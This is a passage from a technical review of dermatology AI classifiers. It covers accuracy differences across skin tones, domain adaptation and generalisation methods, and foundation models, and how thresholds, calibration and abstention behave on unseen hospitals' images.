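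Doctors are also less accurate on dark skin. On DDI's common diseases, three dermatologists found 93% of cancers on light skin and 62% on dark skin. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, showed doctors 364 pictures of 46 diseases, spread almost evenly across skin tones. Overall, doctors were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. The gap also exists within single diseases. For dermatologists' first diagnosis, it was 18 points for atopic dermatitis, a form of eczema, and 20 for Lyme disease.

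Two findings suggest that experience matters. Primary care doctors who saw mostly white patients had a larger gap in accuracy between light and dark skin, at seven points. A classifier that the researchers trained for the experiment was about equally accurate across skin types, so lower accuracy on dark skin is not inevitable.

Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, reviewed 16 studies of doctors and medical students. Accuracy was lower on darker skin in 11, higher in three and not significantly different in two. The direction of the difference also depended on the disease. Some studies found that participants recognised tinea versicolor, a fungal infection that changes skin colour, better on darker skin. Ding and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low.

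Skin tone can affect the labels as well as the pictures. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* reports that, for the same disease, the odds of annotators marking redness on dark skin were about a sixth of those on light skin. If the difference arose because annotators missed redness on dark skin, a classifier trained on their annotations would learn to miss it too.

Other evidence is harder to interpret because disease and skin tone vary together. In *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, the pooled AUROC was 0.89 for skin types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI, but not all six studies behind these figures held the disease mix fixed. *Burn Extent and Fitzpatrick Skin Tone Assessment from Clinical Photographs* (2026) shows how such a comparison can mislead. Three general-purpose AI models made larger errors in estimating the size of burns on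 dark skin, but those burns were also larger, and after adjustment for size the difference in error was no longer distinguishable from zero. The study had only 29 pictures of dark skin, so this result does not show that the models did equally well across skin tones.

The Google and Stanford study has the same weakness. Rikhye and colleagues found no association between skin type and the classifier's errors, but only 63 of their cases were recorded as skin type V or VI. On the 53 of these with clinicians' photographs, the classifier's accuracy was 62% (interval 49% to 74%), compared with 67% for types I and II. These cases are too few to rule out a gap of more than ten points.

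### What data would separate the two causes

A test that separates the effect of unfamiliar diseases from the effect of skin tone needs familiar and unfamiliar diseases on both light and dark skin. All four groups should come from the same clinics, with the same cameras, list of diagnoses and method of confirming them. Comparing light and dark skin within each disease would then measure the effect of skin tone, and comparing familiar and unfamiliar diseases within each skin tone would measure the effect of unfamiliarity. The test would also show whether the two effects combine. ModelDerm's results on DDI suggest they do, because its gap between light and dark skin appeared only when the test included rare diseases.

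Comparing sensitivity between two groups of patients requires many more cancers than the matched groups in the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) dataset contain, which is fewer than 50 each. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 70% to 60%, researchers would need about 360 cancers in each group. Detecting a fall from 70% to 50% would require more than 90 in each.

*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* recommends measuring skin tone where possible and warns against using race or ethnicity as a substitute. The Fitzpatrick scale is also a poor measure of skin tone, because it was designed to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, not skin colour.

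Such a test would show where a classifier fails, but not whether more training images would help. To find that out, researchers could train several versions on the same number of images, varying only the share of dark skin in some and only the range of diseases in others, and score them all on the same four groups. Doctors who mostly treat patients with dark skin could diagnose the same pictures. If they did equally well on both skin tones, the pictures of dark skin would not be inherently harder, and other doctors' errors would more likely come from lack of experience. Ding and colleagues found no study from a place where most patients have dark skin.

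## Training methods for new sources, and when a source stops being unseen

A few training methods have raised scores on sources held out of training, by about four points of accuracy in one study and eight points of AUROC in another. The most striking published gain, a 63.5% relative rise in sensitivity to skin cancers, comes from a method that trained on unlabelled images from the test source. Such a method may help the hospital that supplied the images, but its score there does not predict its performance at hospitals whose images it has not trained on.

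Researchers call the source on which they test a method the target. What a test there can support depends on what the method took from it:

| Taken from the target | Typical methods | What a score on the target supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Domain generalisation | Performance at a hospital that has supplied nothing |
| Its disease mix | Reweighting, resampling | Performance at a hospital that knows how common each disease is among its patients |
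| Unlabelled images | Domain adaptation, some synthetic images | Performance at a hospital that supplies images and has the classifier retrained before use |
| Labelled images | Fine-tuning, supervised adaptation | Performance on new patients at the same hospital |

A source is still held out in the first two rows, but in the last two it has supplied training images, even if researchers describe the test as out-of-domain.

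### Nothing from the target: linear-dependency regularisation

Domain generalisation methods use only the training sources. The method of Li and colleagues, linear-dependency regularisation, adds two penalties to ordinary training. It works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images from all the training sources.
2. Pass them through a network (here ResNet-18) that turns each image into a list of features.
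3. For each feature, have a second network output a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and draw a random value from that normal distribution.
4. Stack the values in a matrix Z, with one row per image.
5. Predict the diagnosis from each row with a single linear layer.

Training minimises

L = L_c + λ₁ σ_{C+1}(Z) + λ₂ KL

where L_c is the usual penalty for wrong diagnoses, C is the number of diagnoses, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the other two terms.

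The singular values of Z, listed from largest to smallest as σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how far its rows extend in perpendicular directions. With seven diagnoses, the method pushes the eighth singular value towards zero, so that the features vary in only seven directions. Li and colleagues reason that many differences between medical images, such as brightness, are roughly linear, so the features of one hospital's melanomas should be a weighted sum of the features of melanomas from other hospitals.

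The KL term for each feature is ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²), which is zero when the mean μ is 0 and the standard deviation s is 1. It keeps the features from every source in the same range. The aim is for a new hospital's features to fall in that range too.

Li and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the loss at a related new source, Mε + log C, where M is a constant, ε is the largest loss on the training sources, and C is the number of diagnoses. This limit guarantees very little, because even when ε is zero, the network could do as badly as a program that guesses by giving every diagnosis equal probability, which has a loss of exactly log C.

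Li and colleagues' method raised average accuracy on the six held-out skin datasets from 0.629 with ordinary training to 0.670. Three other domain generalisation methods averaged 0.640 to 0.646. Gains on the individual datasets ranged from 1.7 points on PH2, which is one more correct answer among 60 test images, to 7.1 points on UDA. Li and colleagues also used UDA to compare different versions of their method. If those comparisons influenced the final version, UDA was not fully held out.

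The average gain of 4.1 points is small compared with the differences between sources. With the new method, accuracy still ranged from 0.28 on Dermofit to 0.93 on SONIC, a spread about 16 times the average gain. Applying the prediction formula for a new source to the six gains gives an interval from −2 to 10 points, so the method would probably help at a seventh source but might not.

Adding training data improved accuracy more than the method did. With HAM10000 as the only training source, the method raised average accuracy from 0.409 to 0.523. Ordinary training on HAM10000 and five other datasets reached 0.629.

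### Only the disease mix

A hospital can often count its diagnoses without sharing any images, and a developer can use those counts to adjust a classifier's probabilities. If p_d is the share of diagnosis d in the training data and q_d is its share at the hospital, the developer multiplies the probability of each diagnosis by q_d/p_d and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a classifier trained on 10% melanomas and 90% moles gives an image a 25% probability of melanoma. At a hospital where half the lesions are melanomas and the rest are moles, the correction gives 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 for melanoma and 0.75 × 0.56 = 0.42 for a mole, or 75% and 25% after rescaling.

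The correction assumes that each disease looks the same at both places, so a test on the hospital's images can still show errors caused by an unfamiliar camera or a shortcut. Each disease's share of cases should come from earlier records, because taking it from the test cases would reveal something about the answers, such as the absence of carcinomas.

In the Google and Stanford study, resampling the training cases to match Stanford's disease mix recovered several points. The study's recalibration used labelled Stanford cases, so it belongs in the last row of the table. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Reliable and Fair Skin Lesion Diagnosis via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, found a strong correlation between test error and differences in disease mix when classifiers had to choose among several diagnoses. Sources with a different disease mix may also have different images,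 so the correlation alone does not show how much correcting for disease mix would recover.

### Unlabelled images: adversarial adaptation

Hospitals have far more images than confirmed diagnoses. Unsupervised domain adaptation combines labelled images from the training source with unlabelled ones from the target. The best-known adversarial method is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which has three parts. One network turns images into features, a second predicts the diagnosis from the features, and a third, the discriminator, predicts which source the image came from. Let L_d be the error on diagnoses, measured on labelled images only, and L_s the discriminator's error on images from both sources. Training alternates between two adjustments:

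- The discriminator changes to reduce L_s.
- The other two networks change to reduce L_d − λL_s, which rewards features that predict the diagnosis but leave the discriminator guessing.

If training succeeds, the features no longer reveal the source, and a diagnosis rule learned on one source is more likely to work on the other.

Training features to hide their source from a discriminator can fail when the sources differ in disease mix. Suppose 10% of the lesions at one hospital and 41% at another are melanomas, the rest are moles, and the features contain only the correct diagnosis. A discriminator that assigned every melanoma to the second hospital and every mole to the first would be right on 65.5% of a sample drawn equally from both. Reducing its accuracy to chance would require making melanomas and moles harder to tell apart.

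Chamarthi and colleagues compared eight adaptation methods. They reused Fogelberg and colleagues' 11 groups of images, divided by hospital, age and body site. The reference group from HAM10000 was the labelled source, and the other ten were the targets. For each target and method, they adapted a ResNet-50 network and compared it with one trained on the source alone. Averaging their AUROCs by hospital gives:

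| Method | HAM10000 (3 groups) | Barcelona (4 groups) | New York (3 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| DAN | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| JAN | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| DANN | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| ADDA | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| CDAN | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| BSP | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| AFN | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| MCC | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

DANN, ADDA, CDAN and BSP are adversarial, while DAN and JAN match statistics of the features, such as their averages. Every method except DAN gained about ten points on the Barcelona images. For New York patients aged 30 or under, no method raised the AUROC and seven lowered it, although that group has only 37 melanomas.

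The gains on HAM10000's own groups are almost as large as those on Barcelona's. The HAM10000 images come from the same clinics as the training images, so the gains may come from something other than removing differences between hospitals, such as training on more images.

Two choices by Chamarthi and colleagues could have let the methods use diagnoses that a hospital without labels would not have. They kept the best of 20 training epochs in each round but do not say which images they used to choose it. If they used target images with diagnoses, the scores are too high, especially for the group of palm and sole lesions in HAM10000, which has 15 melanomas spread over five rounds. They also balanced melanomas and moles in each training batch, which would require diagnoses for the target images if those were balanced too.

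Each adapted network was tested only on the target it had adapted to. The benchmark therefore supports adapting a classifier separately for each hospital, but gives no evidence about a hospital that contributed no images.

In *Domain Adaptation for Skin Lesion* (2025), Sultana, Lu and colleagues studied a larger change, from dermoscopic images to clinical photographs. They assembled a varied collection of photographs, called IMPS, from existing datasets to test how well the adapted networks generalise. Unsupervised methods, particularly DANN, did better than supervised ones, which also learn from the diagnoses of the target photographs. This may be because learning the diagnoses in one collection fits a network more closely to that collection. The researchers warn that tests on a few datasets can give an incomplete picture, and call for tests on photographs from outside their study.

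### Synthetic images

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, also used unlabelled images, but to train a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. The model could produce pictures of a requested disease in a requested type of patient, such as a woman. The researchers then trained a classifier on 75% synthetic and 25% real images.

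The 16,530 labelled teledermatology cases came from Hawaii and California and covered 27 conditions. The two outside test sets were 6,639 images from Australia, mostly of high-risk conditions, and 3,900 from Colombia. The main measure was sensitivity to melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma.

In one experiment, the researchers limited one sex to at most 100 training samples. Training with synthetic images raised sensitivity by 27.3% on US cases and 63.5% on the Australian images, relative to a classifier trained without them. These are relative increases, not percentage points. Because sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, the original Australian figure must have been below about 61%. The comparison favoured synthetic images because the sex that was scarce in training was the more common one in Australia.

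The classifier never trained on real Australian or Colombian images, but Ktena and colleagues state that the image generator trained on unlabelled images from both sources. The Australian dataset and the Australian test set both contain 6,639 images, so the generator probably trained on the test images. The results therefore support using the method at a hospital that can supply its images beforehand, but do not show a 63.5% gain at an unseen hospital.

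Their other two experiments came closer to testing that. For chest X-rays, both the generator and the classifier were trained on one dataset, and the average AUROC on an untouched dataset rose by a relative 5.2%. For the lymph-node slides of Camelyon17, the generator was trained only on images from the three training hospitals. Combining synthetic images with random colour changes raised accuracy at the test hospital by a relative 48.5% over a network trained with neither. Most of that gain came from the colour changes, since adding synthetic images to them raised accuracy by only a relative 3.2%.

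These figures cannot show how much the Australian images contributed, because the measures and diseases differ. To find out, researchers would have to train a second skin image generator without those images and repeat the same test.

### Labelled images

Once a method trains on diagnoses from the target, its score on that target is an in-domain result. *Enhancing Skin Lesion Classification Generalization with Active Domain Adaptation* (Ye, 2024) first trains a network on unlabelled images from all available skin datasets, including the target, and later adapts it to the target using active learning, in which an algorithm picks the images most worth labelling. This can save doctors time, but both stages use target images, so the target is no longer unseen.

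*Selective Alignment Transfer for Domain Adaptation in Skin Lesion Analysis*, by Sultana, Lu and colleagues, describes SAT-DA, a method that uses labelled dermoscopic images and labelled photographs. It weights each feature between 0 and 1 and trains the network so that the weighted features have similar averages in both sources. On Derm7pt photographs, its AUROC was 0.825, compared with 0.683 for a network trained only on dermoscopic images.

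The researchers split Derm7pt's paired images by diagnosis but do not mention keeping both pictures of a lesion on the same side of the split, so some test lesions may have appeared in training. Their test of the method's components is also hard to interpret, because the network scored 0.556 on the photographs without the three additions, while ordinary training on both image types scored 0.735 elsewhere in the study.

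Local labels are still valuable to the hospital that has them. Bezerra and colleagues designed DermAI for continuous use, so that a clinic's collection can grow and developers can keep refining the model. Testing the refined model on later patients from that clinic would measure how well it works there, but would give little evidence about its performance at other clinics.

### Foundation models

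PanDerm's developers pretrained it on 2.1 million images from 11 clinical sources, including photographs, dermoscopic images and microscope images of biopsies. The preprint of *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports that PanDerm's average AUROC on eight benchmarks improved as the number of pretraining skin images grew from 0.8 to 1.8 million. The published paper reports that PanDerm performed best on all the tasks tested, across 28 benchmarks, often with only 10% of the labelled data.

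Needing fewer labels does not show that a model works at an unseen hospital. PanDerm's developers split HAM10000 and BCN20000 each into training and test images, so the scores on them are in-domain even if neither dataset was part of the pretraining. Testing transfer would require adapting PanDerm to one dataset and scoring it on another that shares no institution with the 11 pretraining sources.

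A more recent comparison, in *ADAPT* (Sağlam, Özen and Yanikoglu, 2026), found no advantage for PanDerm over SwinV2, a general-purpose network pretrained on everyday photographs. Among several networks fine-tuned on eight skin classification tasks, PanDerm had an average macro-F1 of 0.597 and SwinV2 had 0.613. The comparison included only "Base"-sized networks, whereas PanDerm's preprint describes a larger one, so the result may not apply to the full model.

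The paper's own model, also called ADAPT, was SwinV2 trained further on about 121,000 unlabelled images from the ISIC archive. It learned to predict the features of a whole image from a copy with 75% of its patches hidden. This training raised the average to about 0.656.

To prevent leakage, Sağlam and colleagues searched for near-identical images and removed every group that included a validation or test image. But the pretraining data contained the training images of BCN20000, the 2018 ISIC challenge and MILK10k (a set of paired photographs and dermoscopic images). The researchers then fine-tuned each network on labelled images from the same dataset they tested it on. They kept only PH2 entirely for testing, and there the networks outlined lesions instead of diagnosing them. It therefore remains unknown how much ADAPT or PanDerm would gain at an unseen hospital.

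### Gains on sources that no method touched

A better test for adaptation methods comes from Sultana, Yap and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiDA-M*. Their method trains on labelled dermoscopic images and unlabelled photographs from MILK10k. A teacher network also receives estimates of visual signs, such as ulceration, from the foundation model MONET. A student network then learns to reproduce the teacher's features from the image alone. The researchers froze the student and tested it for melanoma on datasets that had played no part in training or adaptation. The AUROCs were:

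| Untouched test set | No adaptation | DANN | *CoFiDA-M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIDAS, dermoscopic | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Derm7pt, dermoscopic | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| HAM10000 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| MIDAS, photographs | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Derm7pt, photographs | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The average gain of eight points is encouraging, and five of the six scores improved. The published average of 0.675 for photographs includes MILK10k; the average on the three untouched sets is 0.62. Seven of the fourteen other methods compared had a lower average on the untouched sets than the network without adaptation. DANN did slightly worse than no adaptation on the photographs, although it succeeded in the IMPS study.

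The gain is less certain than it appears in the table. MONET was trained on the medical literature, which may include some of the test images. The standard deviations over five training runs, mostly below 0.2 percentage points, also look too small. If they are proportions rather than percentage points, the results for *CoFiDA-M* on the untouched sets typically varied by about six points between runs, almost as much as the average gain.

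SAT-DA also did well on datasets it had not trained on. Across three pairs of training source and target, its AUROC on the four remaining datasets averaged 0.75, compared with 0.70 for DANN and 0.71 for LIC, the best of the other supervised methods. The study reports no scores on those datasets for a network without adaptation, so the benefit of adaptation itself is unclear.

The evidence for skin images thus suggests that training methods bring modest gains on untouched sources and that no method helps everywhere. The gains of four and eight points cannot be compared, because one is in accuracy over seven diagnoses and the other is in AUROC for melanoma.

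### Reserving one more source

A stronger design keeps one source for adaptation and another for the final test:

1. Reserve the final source before training begins, and check that neither its images nor its institution appears in any pretraining data.
2. Divide the patients at the adaptation source into two groups, and use only unlabelled images from the first group.
3. Train one model with adaptation and one without, using the same labelled images, starting network and amount of tuning.
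4. Choose all settings on other data, then freeze both models.
5. Score both models once on the second group of patients and once on the final source.

Suppose adaptation raises the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.79 at the adaptation source, but only from 0.68 to 0.69 at the final source. The method would then help a hospital that can adapt the model to its own images, but would do little for one that wants to install it unchanged.

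If every hospital is going to adapt the model, researchers should test the adaptation procedure along with the model. At the final source, they would fix all settings in advance, adapt the model on unlabelled images from some patients, and test it on images from other patients. The result would apply to hospitals that supply images before using the model, so a report should state how many images the procedure needs.

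Researchers can repeat the design with different sources in each role. Six sources allow 30 combinations of adaptation source and final source, but the results come from the same six hospitals or datasets. Treating them as 30 independent tests would greatly overstate the precision of the prediction for a seventh.

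## Thresholds, calibration and unfamiliar diseases on a new source

A classifier can rank the lesions at a new hospital as well as before and still miss more cancers, because the threshold that turns its scores into decisions was set on data from elsewhere. Its probabilities may also be wrong there, and it seldom flags a disease that was absent from its training data. Developers can let a classifier refer doubtful cases to a doctor, but in one 2026 test on an unseen source, the classifier would have referred almost nine cases in ten.

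### Same ranking, worse decisions

Suppose a classifier flags every lesion with a score of 0.5 or more. Its developers chose that threshold at one hospital, and a second hospital now uses it. Five melanomas and five moles from each get these scores:

| | Old hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the melanomas | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.70, 0.55, 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 |
| Scores of the moles | 0.55, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 |
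| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40% |
| Specificity | 80% | 100% |

At both hospitals, the melanoma has the higher score in 24 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is the same. But all the scores are lower at the new hospital, and only two of its five melanomas reach 0.5. A threshold of 0.25 would bring sensitivity and specificity back to 80%.

In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on HAM10000 and Derm7pt and tested it on PAD-UFES-20, a set of phone pictures from Brazil. The classifier uses the image and patient details to choose the most probable of four diagnoses. Its AUROC for melanoma was 0.862 on the training sources and 0.863 on PAD-UFES-20, but its sensitivity to melanoma fell from 67% to 41%. It labelled 43% of the melanomas in PAD-UFES-20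 as moles.

The ranking may still have got worse. The AUROC for melanoma compares melanomas with all other lesions. Moles made up 81% of those other lesions in the training sources, while 64% were basal cell carcinomas in PAD-UFES-20. If basal cell carcinomas are easier than moles to tell from melanomas, this change in the mix could have hidden a poorer ranking of melanomas against moles. The Brazilian test also had only 52 images of melanoma.

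Pınar, Yağın and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, trained six networks on HAM10000 and tested them on 15,172 images from BCN20000. Balanced accuracy fell by an average of 25 points, to between 40% and 48%. AUROC averaged 0.94 on HAM10000 but was between 0.80 and 0.84 on BCN20000, so the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from about 6% to 18%. Changing the decision threshold cannot correct those rankings, so the researchers are only partly right to attribute the drop in accuracy to the threshold rather than to the networks' ability to rank. They did not try new thresholds on BCN20000, so the size of each effect is unknown.

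A hospital cannot tell from a fall in sensitivity alone, such as MEL-IA's for melanoma, which of the two problems a classifier has. To find out, it needs its own labelled cases, some for choosing a new threshold and others for testing it. Even with 50 cancers in the test group, a sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

A well-chosen threshold can still give unstable decisions. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, examined 79 lesions that clinicians had photographed more than once for remote consultations. For 24 of them, the classifier's decision depended on which photograph it received.

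### Prevalence and the meaning of a positive result

Even if sensitivity and specificity hold, positive results are much less reliable where cancer is rare. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, a classifier gives these results for 1,000 lesions:

| | 30% malignant | 2% malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions flagged | 270 of 300 | 18 of 20 |
| Benign lesions flagged | 140 of 700 | 196 of 980 |
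| Flagged lesions that are malignant | 270 of 410 (66%) | 18 of 214 (8%) |
| Unflagged lesions that are malignant | 30 of 590 (5%) | 2 of 786 (0.3%) |

The share of flagged lesions that are malignant is the positive predictive value. With prevalence π, it is

sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

In Shakir and colleagues' test, 52% of the lesions that the classifier called melanoma in the training sources were melanomas, compared with 21% of those it called melanoma in PAD-UFES-20. Melanomas made up 14% of all images in the training sources and 4% in PAD-UFES-20. Recalculating the 52% with the new prevalence but the original sensitivity and specificity also gives 21%, so the change in prevalence is enough to explain the whole drop. Sensitivity was lower in PAD-UFES-20, but this made little difference because specificity was slightly higher.

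Basal cell carcinoma shows the opposite effect. It made up 5% of the training images and 61% of the Brazilian ones. The positive predictive value rose from 74% to 96%, even though sensitivity fell from 79% to 65%. The F1 score, which combines predictive value and sensitivity, barely changed.

### Correcting probabilities for a new prevalence

When the only outcomes are malignant and benign, the correction for disease mix can be written in terms of odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 60% is odds of 1.5. If the share of malignant cases changes from π to π′, the corrected odds are

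odds′ = odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

If a classifier was trained where 30% of cases were malignant and is used where 2% are, its predicted odds can be corrected by multiplying them by the ratio of new to old prior odds, which is 1/21. A lesion with a predicted probability of 60% then has odds of 1.5/21 = 0.071, or a probability of about 7%. A clinic that biopsies every lesion with at least a 10% chance of cancer would biopsy this lesion based on the original probability but not the corrected one. The correction keeps the lesions in the same order, so the AUROC does not change.

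The formula follows from Bayes' rule, in which the odds of malignancy equal the prior odds times p(x|malignant)/p(x|benign). This ratio compares how often malignant and benign lesions produce such an image, and here it is 3.5. The correction replaces the prior odds but keeps the 3.5, so it fails if lesions also look different in the new clinic's images. For example, if the clinic's camera makes many benign lesions look like this one, the ratio might be 1, and the true probability would be 2% rather than 7%.

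The predicted probabilities must also have been well calibrated at the old prevalence. If the network was trained on artificially balanced batches, the old prevalence is the share of malignant images in those batches, not the share in the hospital.

A test by Shakir and colleagues bears on the assumption that each disease looks the same in both sources. They repeatedly drew 52 images of each diagnosis from both the training sources and PAD-UFES-20, keeping the classifier's answers unchanged. If the assumption held, the scores would have matched apart from chance. Before the diagnoses were balanced, macro-F1 was 74.3% on the training sources and 54.9% on PAD-UFES-20. Afterward, it was 76.6% and 61.7%. Most of the gap remained, so correcting for prevalence could not have closed it.

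*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) covers 30 medical image tasks and recommends estimating prevalence at the new site, then recalibrating, then setting the decision rule and choosing the metric. According to *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), prevalence can vary with the season and with how a clinic selects its cases, so the estimate may need updating.

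### Measured calibration

To draw a calibration curve, researchers group cases by predicted probability. For each group, they plot the average predicted probability against the share of cases in which the prediction was correct. The points of a well-calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal, so about 70% of the predictions made with 70% probability are correct. When there are several possible diagnoses, researchers usually plot confidence, which is the probability of the chosen diagnosis, against accuracy.

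The expected calibration error is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident on 60 images and right on 48 of them (80%), and 60% confident on another 40 and right on 24 (60%). The error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points. It does not show whether the classifier was overconfident or underconfident.

In 2021, Young and colleagues used seven datasets to test the calibration of classifiers that distinguish melanomas from moles. They first calibrated each classifier by temperature scaling on validation images, but their main classifier was still overconfident on every test set. On 101 lesions from remote consultations at a veterans' hospital in San Francisco, its accuracy was 77.2%, compared with the 90.7% they expected from its accuracy on validation images. Calibration failed there even though the hospital's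 own dermatology clinic had supplied some of the training images.

The 2026 studies disagree about how badly calibration suffers on a new source:

| Networks | Calibration error in-domain | Calibration error on the new source |
|---|---|---|
| Shakir and colleagues, before scaling | 6.1% | 21.1% |
| Shakir and colleagues, scaled on the training sources | 3.4% | 11.6% |
| Pınar and colleagues, scaled on HAM10000 | 2.7–3.8% | 2.9–5.8% |
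| Pınar and colleagues, scaled again on Barcelona images | Not applicable | 3.7–4.6% |

Scaling fitted on the training sources reduced the error of Shakir and colleagues' classifier on PAD-UFES-20, but the error was still more than three times as high as on in-domain data. It also varied with age, from 7% for patients under 40 to 19% for those aged 40 to 59.

Pınar and colleagues' networks stayed fairly well calibrated even though their accuracy fell from 71–77% to 52–55%, so their average confidence must have fallen almost as much. Balanced accuracy still dropped by 25 points. Refitting the temperature on 961 Barcelona images improved calibration for two of the six networks and slightly worsened it for the other four. A single temperature can only make all the predictions more confident or all of them less confident, so it cannot correct errors that differ between diagnoses.

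Temperature scaling can also do harm. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, found that a temperature fitted on one dataset did not consistently improve calibration on another and made the models more confident in their wrong answers. The fitted temperatures were below 1, which pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1.

### Diseases absent from training

Recalibrating a classifier does not give it an output for a disease outside its list of categories. The 2019 ISIC challenge tested how classifiers handle unfamiliar diseases by including images of scars, eczema, psoriasis, infections and other conditions that were absent from the training data. The correct answer for all of them was a ninth category, "not trained".

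Combalia and colleagues report two figures for how often algorithms gave that answer:

- The 11% is the average for the 25 best algorithms on all such images in the test set.
- The 6% is the average for all the algorithms in a comparison with 18 dermatologists, who classified images from a pool of 1,269. The dermatologists were right on 26% of the untrained diseases, and the three best algorithms on 1%.

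The two figures therefore differ in the algorithms and the images. Among all challenge submissions, the median algorithm recognised only about 1%, so a minority of algorithms raised the averages.

The top 25 algorithms had a slight ability to tell unfamiliar diseases from familiar ones, though far too little to be useful. They called 11% of unfamiliar diseases unfamiliar, compared with only 2% of moles and at most 8% of any trained diagnosis. Combalia and colleagues compare the 11% with chance, since there were nine categories, but an algorithm that guessed at random would also call 11% of moles unfamiliar.

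Many of the wrong answers were cancer diagnoses. The top 25 algorithms called 47% of the images malignant: 32% basal cell carcinoma, 8% melanoma and 7% squamous cell carcinoma. They labelled 44% of scars as basal cell carcinoma, perhaps because both are pink. Combalia and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to many unnecessary biopsies. The number of biopsies would depend on how often doctors submitted scars and rashes to the classifier, and on whether they followed its advice.

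A classifier's confidence does not reliably drop when it is given an unfamiliar disease. Young and colleagues tested their melanoma classifier on 1,650 actinic and seborrhoeic keratoses, which it had not been trained on, and its confidence was about the same as for melanomas.

Shakir and colleagues tested three scores for detecting unfamiliar diseases on 362 DDI images whose diagnoses their classifier could not give. The AUROC for separating these images from familiar ones was 0.50 for a score based on the highest probability, 0.52 for one based on how evenly the probability was spread over the diagnoses, and 0.60 for one based on the network's raw outputs. The DDI images also came from another hospital, which should have made them easier to detect.

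Training a network to ignore the source may make it harder to detect images from another source. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (Tran, 2026) tested eight scores on networks trained adversarially to make ISIC and PAD-UFES-20 images hard to tell apart. Most of the scores had AUROCs of about 0.40 for picking out the PAD-UFES-20 images, which is worse than guessing. Simple classifiers trained to predict the source from the same features reached 0.72 to 0.81, so the features still contained information about the source that the scores did not capture. PAD-UFES-20 had supplied unlabelled training images, so this was not a test on a held-out source.

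### Abstention

A classifier abstains when it gives no diagnosis and refers the case to a doctor, usually because its confidence is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If it answers 40 of 100 cases and gets four wrong, coverage is 40% and selective risk is 10%.

Varying the threshold gives a risk–coverage curve, and a smaller area under the curve means the classifier is better at abstaining on the cases it would get wrong. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) also uses generalised risk, the share of all cases that the classifier answers incorrectly, which is 4% in this example.

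Abstention depends on the order of the confidence scores, while calibration depends on their values, so a classifier can do well on one and badly on the other. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) points out that studies usually report only one.

Shakir and colleagues combined several measures of uncertainty into one score and used the training sources to set the threshold for accepting a prediction. The classifier classified 32% of in-domain cases, with 98% accuracy, but 11.5% of PAD-UFES-20 cases, with 93% accuracy. With confidence alone as the score, it classified 7% of PAD-UFES-20 cases, with 86% accuracy.

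A looser threshold raised coverage on PAD-UFES-20 to 34%, close to the original in-domain coverage, but accuracy was then 87%, compared with 98% in-domain. Shakir and colleagues do not report how many of the cases the classifier answered were melanomas. Most PAD-UFES-20 images show basal cell carcinoma, so accuracy could be high even if the classifier missed every melanoma among the cases it answered.

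They also tested conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of one. Developers use labelled cases to choose a cut-off so that the set will contain the correct diagnosis in, say, 90% of similar cases. This target holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. The sets contained the correct diagnosis in 90% of in-domain cases and 84% of PAD-UFES-20 cases. When the classifier answered only for sets with a single diagnosis, its accuracy was 90% in-domain and 65% on PAD-UFES-20.

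Training a network to abstain has not clearly helped. Young and colleagues trained classifiers with an option to abstain, but these were no better at choosing which cases to answer than ordinary classifiers that abstained when confidence was low.

Abstention can also affect some patients more than others. The filter for unfamiliar images in *CAMEO* rejected 7% of HAM10000 test images and 37% of the outside images of dark skin. A clinic using it might refer patients with dark skin about five times as often, although the outside images may also come from different cameras and clinics.

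### What to report beyond AUROC

A study that tests a classifier on a new source should also report:

- The threshold, the data on which the developers chose it, and the sensitivity and specificity it gives on the new source, with confidence intervals.
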